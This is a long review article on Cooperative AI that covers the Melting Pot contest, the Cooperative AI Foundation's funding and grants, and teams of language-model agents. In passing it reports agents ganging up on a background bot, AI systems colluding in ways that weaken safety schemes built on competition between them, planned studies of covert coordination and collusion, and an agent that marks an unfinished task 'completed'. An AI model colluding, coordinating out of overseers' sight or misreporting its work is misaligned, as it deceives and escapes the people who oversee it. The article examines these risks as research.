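The bots have to behave in distinctive ways, so designers train them with special rewards and combine the trained behavior with simple rules. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans only when others do. The designers watch each bot play 10 to 30 games and reject it if it doesn't behave as they intended.

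### What the contest revealed

The 2023 contest used Clean Up and three other substrates, which involved repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, planting and harvesting, and control of territory. In the final phase, Trivedi and colleagues tested entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst existing method and 1 the best. Eight teams scored above 1.

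The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents, and adjusted the rules after watching how they performed. The rules included ways to find a path around obstacles, dodge attacks, and tell fellow focal agents apart from background bots.

High-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards, and the problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. In one video, two focal agents work together to kill the only bot and then share its territory, much as in the field example. The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams separately in each substrate and used more than one measure of welfare. They also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the practice ones.

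In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which abilities explained the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with its cooperative demands, such as forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels. They dropped duplicates, and they also dropped labels that were associated with higher scores, because a real demand should make a scenario harder.

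They then estimated eight numbers between 0 and 1 for each entry. Seven were abilities, one for each demand, and the eighth was a base chance of doing well when a demand was absent. An entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand, using the ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 at following conventions. In a scenario with none of the demands, its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If the only demand is following a convention, its expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44.

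Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances of success, so they did especially well in cases labelled as requiring no cooperative skill. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This was also true of some entries that had learned their behaviour, so the problem was not limited to entries with hand-written rules.

This analysis also has limits. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly, so Tešić and colleagues drew up profiles only for the other entries. The ability estimates are also based on the focal agents' own rewards, so an entry with a high estimate for reciprocity did well in scenarios labelled as needing it but did not necessarily treat the bots well.

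A result from Melting Pot may not test cooperation with unfamiliar agents. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested agents in the original games without the unfamiliar bots. It also gave every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, which turned mixed-motive games into common-interest ones. This is a reasonable way to study how a team learns, but it removes most of what the contest definition was meant to capture.

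### When the same skills do harm

The winning agents could recognise strangers and used this ability against them. This illustrates the main objection to the field, that skills for cooperating also help agents harm others. Dafoe and colleagues discuss three versions of this objection.

Agents that cooperate well may harm outsiders by doing so. Online reputation systems help criminals trust one another, and companies' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without communicating. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some AI safety proposals rely on AI systems competing with each other, so cooperation between the systems could make those proposals ineffective.

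The four capabilities also help an agent coerce others, or get something from them through threats or force. An agent that understands another's preferences can find that agent's weaknesses. Learning to recognise honest messages also teaches an agent what a convincing lie looks like, and the ability to commit to promises also lets it commit to threats. In Chicken, Ana's commitment prevents a crash, but it leaves Ben worse off than he would be on average without it.

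Cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. A contract works partly because courts can punish whoever breaks it, and competition between groups has often led people to cooperate within their own group. Researchers may therefore find it hard to train AI systems to cooperate without also training them to coerce and compete.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. They argue that cooperation directly helps those who take part, and that harm to others is a secondary effect. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. Their historical evidence is that larger cooperative groups, from cells to states, have tended to do better than smaller groups that lived by preying on others.

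The cancelling argument depends heavily on the words "widely shared". If a company's agents learn to bargain years before its customers' agents do, nothing cancels the company's advantage. The historical argument is weaker still, because a large state may defeat its neighbours without making them better off. Dafoe and colleagues themselves leave open when the benefits outweigh the harms.

They also suggest favouring skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion:

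- Messages that cost nothing to send are fairly safe, because a listener who keeps losing by them can ignore them. This works only if the listener notices the losses.
- Trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations help honest agents more than liars.
- Commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than commitments one agent makes alone. In Chicken, a contract for both drivers to swerve gives each 1, which is more than the 0.75 they average without it.

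They also ask whether researchers could build tests of how readily an AI system resorts to threats and deception. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls its own version of this strategy differential progress. It wants to fund work that advances cooperative skills more than dual-use skills, which are also useful for harm.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Choosing safer skills has limits because understanding other agents is useful for almost any purpose. Researchers therefore began to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, guidance for grant applicants, calls these capabilities and propensities.

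Suppose Ana's assistant works out from Ben's emails that he must meet her before Friday. It could offer him the earliest hour that suits them both, or stall until he accepts the time Ana likes best. Both responses require the same understanding, so the assistant would score the same on a test of that capability either way. Another assistant might be eager to help Ben but fail to notice his deadline. Ben may still miss his meeting because this assistant has a weaker capability, even though its propensity to cooperate is stronger than that of an assistant that stalls.

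The contest score mixed the ability to cooperate with the propensity to do so. An entry could score badly because its agents could not work with unfamiliar bots or because they did not try, and it could score well by driving the bots out. Trivedi and colleagues suggested also measuring the bots' rewards, which would show whether the tested agents had harmed them. This would be closer to a measure of propensity, although agents may also harm others through clumsiness.

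To test an agent's propensity to cooperate, researchers have to give it a chance to exploit someone, make sure that it is able to, and see what it does. Its behavior may depend on the partner, the stakes and whether there are signs that it is being observed. A strong tendency to cooperate is not always desirable, because an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit and may agree to fix prices.

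## The Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 to 2026

The *Nature* comment that repeated the case for Cooperative AI in May 2021 also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity to fund the research. The foundation makes grants, trains early-career researchers, and runs events and contests. It started with a $15 million pledge from one donor. Donations still made up almost all of its income in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

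The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission is to fund research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. It uses "advanced AI" to mean today's powerful systems and those one might expect in the next 10 to 20 years. It looks for research that is important, likely to make progress and unlikely to happen otherwise, since funding one more group may change little if several are already working on a problem. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation wrote that it wanted to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems can be undesirable.

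### The donor and its reasons

The donor is a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. It had assets of around $200 million at the time of the 2022 name change, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In a statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website, the donor described its aim as improving the quality of life of future generations and did not mention conflict. A later version of the EA Forum wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures* lists three more specific aims: reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. It gives cooperative AI as an example of how to pursue the first.

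Clifton's 2020 agenda treats a costly war as a failure to reach and keep a settlement, which helps to explain the connection. Research on credible promises would therefore appeal as much to a donor that fears war as to one that hopes for better trade. It could also make threats more credible, and the foundation has funded some studies of coercion too. Clifton is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and joined the foundation's board in June 2025.

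### Trustees and staff

The five founding trustees were Allan Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. Dafoe was the first chair, and Hadfield later took over. The Charity Commission's register page, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, lists her with other trustees including Dafoe, Clifton and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) announced the appointment of Graepel, a Google DeepMind scientist who had helped write the field's founding papers. The foundation's website still listed Horvitz in May 2026, although the official register did not.

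The foundation had three employees in 2022 and six in 2024, and its website listed a team of 11 in May 2026. Managing director David Norman and research director Lewis Hammond ran it jointly from late 2023.

In spring 2026 the trustees advertised for a chief executive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's notice, *Chief Executive Officer*, said that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected, so the foundation might have to change its activities and even its understanding of cooperative AI. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would take the job in October. She had spent two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in that time.

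### Where the money went

The table combines the Charity Commission's figures with staff numbers from *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, an entry in an online directory of charities.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| **Total spending** | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| **Grants to institutions** | £0 | £1.80m | £0.75m |
| **Employees** | 3 | 5 | 6 |

About 99% of the Cooperative AI Foundation's income in 2023 was one instalment of a four-year, £8.95 million commitment from Polaris Ventures, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). A committee that includes outside advisers reviews grant applications. The trustees make the final decision on grants above £200,000, and the executive team decides on smaller ones.

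The foundation planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. It awarded £657,000, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025). It ended the year with £2.7 million in assets, so a lack of money probably wasn't the main reason it awarded less. There may have been too few good proposals, or too few staff to handle more grants.

By July 2025 the foundation had published details of 17 grants, 12 in a December 2024 list and five in a later announcement. The table shows ten of them.

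| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Carnegie Mellon (Conitzer)** | $500,000 | Game theory and decision theory for machines |
| **Stanford (Gerstenberg and Sadigh)** | $500,000 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| **Washington and Berkeley (Jaques and Levine)** | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| **Michigan (Chakraborty and Wellman)** | $347,424 | Measuring cooperation among competing AI systems |
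| **Washington (Kleiman-Weiner)** | $293,574 | How self-interested agents develop norms |
| **Harvard (Procaccia)** | $233,264 | Making AI serve a group with different preferences |
| **Harvard (Doshi-Velez)** | $213,707 | Helping negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| **Oxford (Foerster and Schroeder de Witt)** | £166,370 | Agents that learn alongside other learners |
| **Center on Long-Term Risk (Taylor)** | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
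| **Uppsala (Hatz)** | 639,830 kronor | Measuring AI systems' ability to coerce |

The Carnegie Mellon grant, which ran from 2021 to 2025, helped Vincent Conitzer set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, or FOCAL. Its researchers study the kinds of problems Conitzer and Oesterheld described, such as how agents should act if they can read each other's programs. The lab also runs workshops and online seminars and hosts visitors. In September 2021, the foundation's donor committed a larger sum, $3 million, directly to the university for FOCAL.

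The Stanford researchers show people simulated agents that affect one another and ask what happened. They expect people to consider what would have happened without an agent's action and what the action reveals about the agent's intentions. For example, an observer might give a robot less credit for moving a box out of another robot's path if the second robot could easily have gone around the box.

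Ariel Procaccia's project at Harvard compares two ways of choosing a policy for a group: voting, and picking the option with the highest product of people's utilities, as in the couriers' bargaining. Using the product avoids some of the difficulty of comparing how strongly different people feel. Suppose one plan gives Ana a utility of 7 and Ben 2, while another gives them 4 each. The first plan has the higher total, 9 to 8. Doubling the numbers used to record Ben's utility would give the second plan the higher total, 12 to 11. The second plan has the higher product on either scale.

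The grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk most closely matches the donor's worry about conflict. Mia Taylor is testing whether a model exposed to more examples of a goal, such as harming others out of spite, is more likely to acquire that goal when developers later train it with rewards. Sophia Hatz at Uppsala is looking for practical ways to measure coercive abilities, some of which agents also need to cooperate.

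### Fellowships, summer schools and contests

The foundation launched a fellowship for PhD students in 2024. Tilli reports that it chose 16 fellows from 150 applications. For the next cohort it chose 14 from 240, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. That announcement puts the increase in applications at 35%, but the published totals imply 60%. One of the new fellows plans to study how agents coordinate covertly, and another wants to place decoy agents in a simulated research team to see whether the other agents will collude.

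All fellows get money for travel and computing. In the 2026 round, the highest-ranked applicants also received up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years. The next round, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing but nothing for tuition or living expenses.

The first summer school, in 2023, had about 50 participants. The 2025 school, held in Marlow, had more than 65, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*. The foundation has also held retreats for senior researchers, including one for about 30 people in 2023.

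The foundation held two contests at NeurIPS. It funded the 2023 contest, which used Melting Pot, with a $134,175 grant to MIT, and 117 teams made 672 submissions. The 2024 contest, for language-model agents in a simulator called Concordia, received 878 submissions from 197 participants.

The evidence that the foundation's activities work comes mostly from participants. In its 2024 survey, 74% of summer-school students said the school had increased their motivation to work in the field. Most participants in that year's retreat said it had led to new collaborations and clarified their priorities. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done the same research anyway. Tilli acknowledges that the report focused on activities and why they were expected to help because many grants had not finished.

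### The joint call of June 2026

On June 11, 2026, the foundation and four larger partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the American philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The full amount is nearly twice the foundation's total spending from 2022 to 2024.

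The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited work on test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, shared infrastructure, and oversight. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious one, with projects lasting one or two years. At the maximum grant sizes, the full $10 million would fund ten large projects or 33 exploratory ones.

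The full conditions are in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*:

- A university or other nonprofit must lead the project. Companies can join as partners, and independent researchers need a nonprofit to manage their award.
- The partners consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem.
- Research that advocates particular policies or laws is out of scope, and recipients may not use the money for lobbying.
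- If Schmidt Sciences pays, overheads may not exceed 10%. It normally pays one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress.
- Each partner may add conditions to the awards it funds.

Schmidt Sciences manages the process. Applications closed on August 8, and decisions are due in autumn 2026. The foundation had not announced any awards by early October.

### Other funders and laboratories

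Alignment research has a larger fund, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which had £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. That averages £450,000 per project, close to the foundation's largest grants. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA support both this fund and the joint call. The Alignment Project also accepts research in game theory and economics, so some researchers could apply to either.

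AI companies had paid for outside safety research before the 2026 call. In 2023, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and several philanthropists committed more than $10 million to testing the most capable models, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The 2026 call is instead about what happens when many agents interact.

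The foundation supports some of the main university laboratories in Cooperative AI. Besides supporting FOCAL, it helped Jakob Foerster expand his laboratory at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher. Google DeepMind also has researchers working on the subject, including Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes.

### How much the field has grown

Fellowship applications, summer school attendance and contest entries have all risen. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website lists seven online seminars in the first half of 2022, none for the next three years, and 14 between June 2025 and September 2026. In 2026, the foundation held workshops and a third PhD fellowship round, and what it called Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship ended.

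These figures show that interest grew, but not how much of the growth the foundation caused. Language-model agents became a popular subject in the same years, and AAMAS received a record number of papers in 2026. Many of the researchers who wrote them may never have dealt with the foundation. Counting papers that use the name "Cooperative AI" would not measure the foundation's effect either, since work on bargaining or multi-agent learning can address the same questions without using that name.

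The research community also remains small and closely connected. Three of the 14 fellows chosen in 2026 have supervisors who had already received grants from the foundation, and three of the foundation's seven advisers had led projects it funded. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a new field with few specialists, but it makes the number of fellows and projects a poor measure of how many independent groups work on the subject.

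### What dependence on a few funders may do

If Macroscopic Ventures lost interest in cooperation, the foundation would need another source of income quickly. Its assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about 19 months of spending at that year's rate. The donor may also affect which questions researchers choose. Someone seeking a grant might study threats between powerful AI systems because the donor worries about them, instead of more ordinary problems, such as how shopping agents should handle complaints. The published grants cover a wide range of subjects, which is some evidence against a narrow focus, but they don't show which questions researchers never proposed.

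The donor also had a financial interest in AI development. Its past investments include two early funding rounds for Anthropic, whose chief executive was one of the foundation's founding trustees. This connection is relevant to judging the foundation's independence, but it doesn't show that the investments or the trusteeship influenced a grant.

Google has several connections to the foundation. Two trustees and three advisers work at Google DeepMind, and one of the advisers also holds a university post. The company helped run the 2023 contest, and one of its papers was among the three that inspired the 2026 call. A company that plans to sell agents has good reason to want them to interact safely. It may have less interest in research on whether one company should supply both the buyer's and the seller's agents in a negotiation, or on how much power a few suppliers should have.

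Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that no single laboratory can solve these problems and that a diverse research community is essential. The call's preference for problems that markets won't solve should also help, as should Schmidt Sciences' role in managing the call. But all the partners consider the applications, so Google has a part in the selection. OpenAI described a more distant role when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's statement that its money would not influence the existing selection process.

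The foundation supports some people who question the companies' priorities. Alistair Letcher, a 2026 fellow, writes that aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else.

The foundation comes closest to addressing concerns about dependence in its advertisement for a chief executive, whose duties include "building a diversified funding base". The joint call brings new funders into the field, but it also gives Google a larger role in deciding which research gets funded.

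## Language-model agents and the older research on multi-agent systems, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, developers began building teams of agents out of large language models, often by giving copies of one model different jobs. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024), a survey, gave two reasons for doing this: each agent can specialise, and interacting agents can simulate complicated real-world situations.

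### How a team is built

Suppose Ana's jam company is thinking of buying Ben's fruit farm, and Ana asks a team of agents for a report. The developer has given each agent a role prompt, a standing instruction such as "You read company accounts and look for debts". One agent, the orchestrator, divides Ana's request into parts, sends them to the others and combines their answers.

An ordinary program runs the team. When an agent's turn comes, the program gives the model its role prompt, the agent's earlier work and any new messages, and the model writes a reply. If the reply calls a tool, such as a web search, the program runs it and returns the result. If the reply is for another agent, the program delivers it. The cycle repeats until the orchestrator accepts the report or the budget runs out.

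Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, lists the choices a developer makes, including which tools each agent may use, who may message whom, which notes they share and who acts next. In one system, Glia, the supervisor has no tools and can only direct a second agent. Akhbari counts something as an agent only if it keeps its own memory between turns, so a critic that doesn't remember earlier drafts is a tool. By this definition, some systems described as teams have only one agent.

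Most of these parts have counterparts in older systems.

| Part | Earlier counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Role prompt** | Hearsay-II's specialist programs | The specialists had different code. Role prompts often steer copies of one model, which may make the same mistakes. |
| **Orchestrator** | The manager in the Contract Net | Nodes bid for jobs using what they knew about themselves. An orchestrator usually assigns jobs without bids. |
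| **Shared memory** | The blackboard | Programs posted guesses in a fixed format. Agents now often post free text, which others may misread. |
| **Messages in ordinary language** | KQML and FIPA messages | The older messages had a declared type. |
| **An agent's own memory** | The beliefs and plans of a belief-desire-intention agent | The memory is mostly a record of past text, with no separate list of intentions that the agent can check or drop. |

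The main resource to save has also changed. In the 1980s, it was bandwidth. Now it is computation, because a language model usually has to reread the conversation before each reply, and the amount it reads grows with every turn. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if messages average K tokens (words or pieces of words) and a conversation lasts T turns, the model reads an average of K(T − 1)/2 tokens of earlier messages per turn. With 50 messages of 200 tokens, that is 4,900 per turn, or 245,000 in all, to write 10,000.

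### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Two protocols now cover much of what agents exchange with the outside world. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. A program called a server offers the tools and provides a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format for each. If Ben's farm runs a server with a tool for checking stock, Ana's agent can read the description, decide that the tool is useful and call it, even if the developers of the two programs have never met.

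In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that hand work to other agents. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. When another agent sends it a message, it can answer at once or open a task, a record of the work with its own ID and status.

For example, Ana's agent asks Ben's agent for the price of fifty boxes of plums delivered by Friday. Ben's agent opens a task and marks it "working", then changes the status to "input required" and asks for the delivery address. Ana's agent answers under the same label, and Ben's agent attaches a quote and marks the task "completed".

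| | FIPA message | Agent2Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| **What it is** | A single message | A record of one piece of work, often covering several messages |
| **How it shows its purpose** | One of 22 performatives, such as "request" | No such label, so the receiver works out the purpose from the content |
| **Content** | An expression in a language the message can name | Text, files or structured data |
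| **Progress** | Further messages, such as "agree" or "failure" | A status, such as working, completed or failed |
| **Formal meaning** | Defined by the sender's beliefs and intentions | None for the content |

A task is therefore closer to one of FIPA's interaction protocols than to a FIPA message. It tracks the work from request to result but does not restrict what the agents say to each other along the way.

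Neither protocol belongs to a single company any more. In June 2025, Google handed Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. MCP went to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed that December. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the new foundation had 146 members by February 2026. Each of the eight top-level members has a seat on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings. Nalley, an Amazon employee who chairs the governing board, credits this neutral arrangement with letting OpenAI and Anthropic develop a joint MCP extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation.

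Nalley also describes a security problem with MCP. Developers normally register an application with a service before the two exchange private data, which gives the service some reason to trust the application. MCP lets clients and servers connect without any prior contact, so an attacker can trick a user into granting access. The protocol's maintainers were working on ways to identify clients and check servers.

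### Can anyone check what a message means?

Earlier critics of FIPA objected that its message definitions depended on the sender's private beliefs, which nobody else could check. Agent2Agent avoids this problem by not defining what agents must believe. An outsider with the record can check that messages have the right format and that an agent marked a task as completed.

However, the record does not show whether the quote is real, because "completed" is only what Ben's agent reports. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that has to make an appointment with one person, finds that person unavailable, and books an appointment with someone else. Under Agent2Agent, that agent could still mark the task as completed, because the protocol does not define what counts as doing what the user asked.

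Wooldridge had shown that examining an agent's program could sometimes settle what the agent knows. This is much harder with a language model, which stores no list of beliefs and may answer the same question differently the next time. The other proposed remedy, public commitments, is easier to adapt. The task record shows who quoted what and when. The companies could agree that a quote binds the seller until a certain date, but they would have to do so themselves because the protocol does not specify what a seller owes after sending a quote.

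### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems for building agent teams. They read 150 records of runs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. Human experts who classified the same records had an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language model to help label 1,642 records.

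| Group of failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions or repeats a step |
| **Misalignment between agents** | 32.3% | An agent ignores what another has told it, or fails to ask about something unclear |
| **Checking the result** | 23.5% | Nobody notices that an answer is wrong |

Failures of teamwork are thus common, but they are not the largest group. The table covers only failures in teams, and a single agent can also ignore instructions or leave its work unchecked, so the table does not show how many of these failures came from using several agents instead of one.

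Later work suggests that the way a team of agents is organised affects how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives case studies in which agents estimated probabilities. When agents criticised one another's estimates, the others persuaded a correct minority to change its view. When agents worked in sequence, later ones accepted weak evidence from earlier ones and turned it into a confident forecast. The case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

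In the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, all the agents shared one orchestrator and one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have separate principals and private information. Some of the failures Cemri and colleagues found, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur in the same form among these agents. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, get worse. There are also new failures, in which agents never discover that another agent has the ability they need, or find it only if their request happens to use the right words. This matters for Agent2Agent, where agents advertise their skills in ordinary language. Labrou, Finin and Peng had already complained that researchers neglected agent directories.

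### When more agents help

To test whether a team is better than one agent when all else is equal, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions and matched the total number of steps they could take. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, team design and task set.

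They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In a decentralised team, agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let agents talk to one another. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the percentage by which two of the team designs exceeded or fell short of it.

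| Tasks | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| **Office work** | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| **Repairing software** | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Orchestrated teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings and a third could study its operations, and none had to wait for the others. In the Minecraft tasks, every team design did worse than a single agent. To make a wall, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents,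 although looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. Sending messages used up steps that the agents needed for the work itself.

Across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to improve and coordination still adds overhead. Their results fit this only loosely. In office work, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, agents that debated as equals did 5.6% better. On command-line tasks, single agents were well below the threshold, yet adding an orchestrator lowered performance. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

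They also fitted a formula to predict success from properties of the model, task and team. It picked the best design in 87% of the combinations they had held back, against 20% for guessing. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. A simpler version that used only the model's strength and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little to the prediction.

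Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not of the number of wrong answers. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they rule out one reason for using a team, which is to spend more on a hard problem, so developers with money to spare may still find a team worthwhile. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. If the threshold holds even roughly, newer models should need teams less often for the same tasks, though people may give them harder tasks.

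*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined larger teams of agents that built applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept growing. This does not show that eight agents built the best applications, since an agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do.

### Models that succeed alone and fail in pairs

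The maze experiment by Davidson and colleagues was designed to separate a model's skill at a task from its skill at working with others, which is hard to do in the studies by Cemri's and Kim's groups. Two agents each had half of a map. Each maze was a six-by-six grid with a shortest route of about seven to nine steps, and the agents had up to 50 turns. The two main rules were that both agents had to agree to a move and that they could make only one move at a time. They had to settle everything else themselves, including how to describe a square.

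The researchers first gave one agent the full map, then gave one agent the map in two halves, and finally gave each half to a separate copy of the agent. About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse when one agent had to combine the halves, and nearly all did worse when two copies had to talk. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

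Success depended a good deal on the first message. OpenAI's o3 began by proposing a coordinate system, stating where the route started and asking for the missing squares. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini explained what its symbols meant but not how it would refer to positions. Together, the two models covered an average of 77% of the distance to the goal when o3 spoke first and 62% when it spoke second. When o3 spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's looser style.

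Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a copy of the weaker model took over. This greatly improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half of the map and so could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less. The researchers think this is probably because o3 copied the style the weaker models were already using.

Mazes are a narrow test, and the researchers are only guessing that the gap is wider in real work. They did check whether the model that graded the conversations favoured any company's agents, and found no sign of it.

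### The dispute over neglected theory

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that builders have borrowed the name "multi-agent systems" and ignored the research. Their co-authors include Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck, who both worked on agents long before language models. La Malfa and colleagues criticise developers for training models to answer users rather than to deal with one another, building test environments that suit only language models, and claiming that surprising group behaviour has emerged without measuring it. They read more than 60 papers that mention such behaviour, and only a few defined a clear measure of it.

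Another complaint is that most teams of language-model agents work in a fixed order or in parallel, whereas agents in the older research acted whenever they had reason to. An agent in a team that works the older way may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch, so it needs a way to store the data or tell the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found 22 works on language-model agents that dealt with this, and for comparison they mentioned a list of more than 1,400 papers on such agents.

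Dignum and Dignum review ten ideas from the older research and judge that current systems lack or rarely use six of them, including negotiation, reputation and explicit intentions, and use the other four only in a weak form. They would start with a traditional agent and let a language model handle the details. If the agent had to book a flight, the traditional part would define which routes are acceptable, check what the model had booked, and ask the user if nothing suitable was left. Dignum and Dignum think that doing nothing is often better than doing the wrong thing, because other agents may act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

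Those who disagree say that general models make most of this unnecessary. La Malfa and colleagues report several of their arguments: an orchestrator can coordinate agents without special training, most practical uses don't need open environments, and better memory and fewer invented facts will remove many current problems. Davidson and colleagues also argue against relying on fixed protocols, because nobody can define one in advance for every situation or make agents with different owners follow it. They conclude that agents must be able to work out how to communicate as they go.

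The experiments support parts of both positions. La Malfa and colleagues cite an early version of the study by Cemri's group, in which misalignment between agents made up 37% of failures, compared with 32.3% in the later version. Joint intentions theory was meant to prevent some of these failures, such as an agent withholding information its team needs. But the theory would not stop an agent from misreading its instructions, and most of the failures are in the other two categories.

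The maze experiment gives good evidence for using a shared vocabulary. If two agents disagree about whether the row or the column comes first, a field that names the coordinate system would prevent the mistake, much as FIPA's ontology field names the vocabulary of a message. Labelling the message "inform" would not help, because both agents already know that it is a statement. The experiment therefore supports the more practical part of the old standards but provides little evidence about their logic of beliefs.

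It also shows that agents can create such a vocabulary themselves. When o3 proposed coordinates in its first message, it was in effect writing a small protocol for that conversation. This supports Davidson and colleagues' view that agents should be able to agree on conventions as they go. In one conversation that a weaker partner began, however, o3 proposed coordinates without trying to establish a shared picture of the whole map. Strong models were also more likely than middling ones to disagree over strategy or the meaning of terms. More capable models generally worked better with copies of themselves, but there were exceptions, so it would be risky to assume that the problem will disappear on its own.

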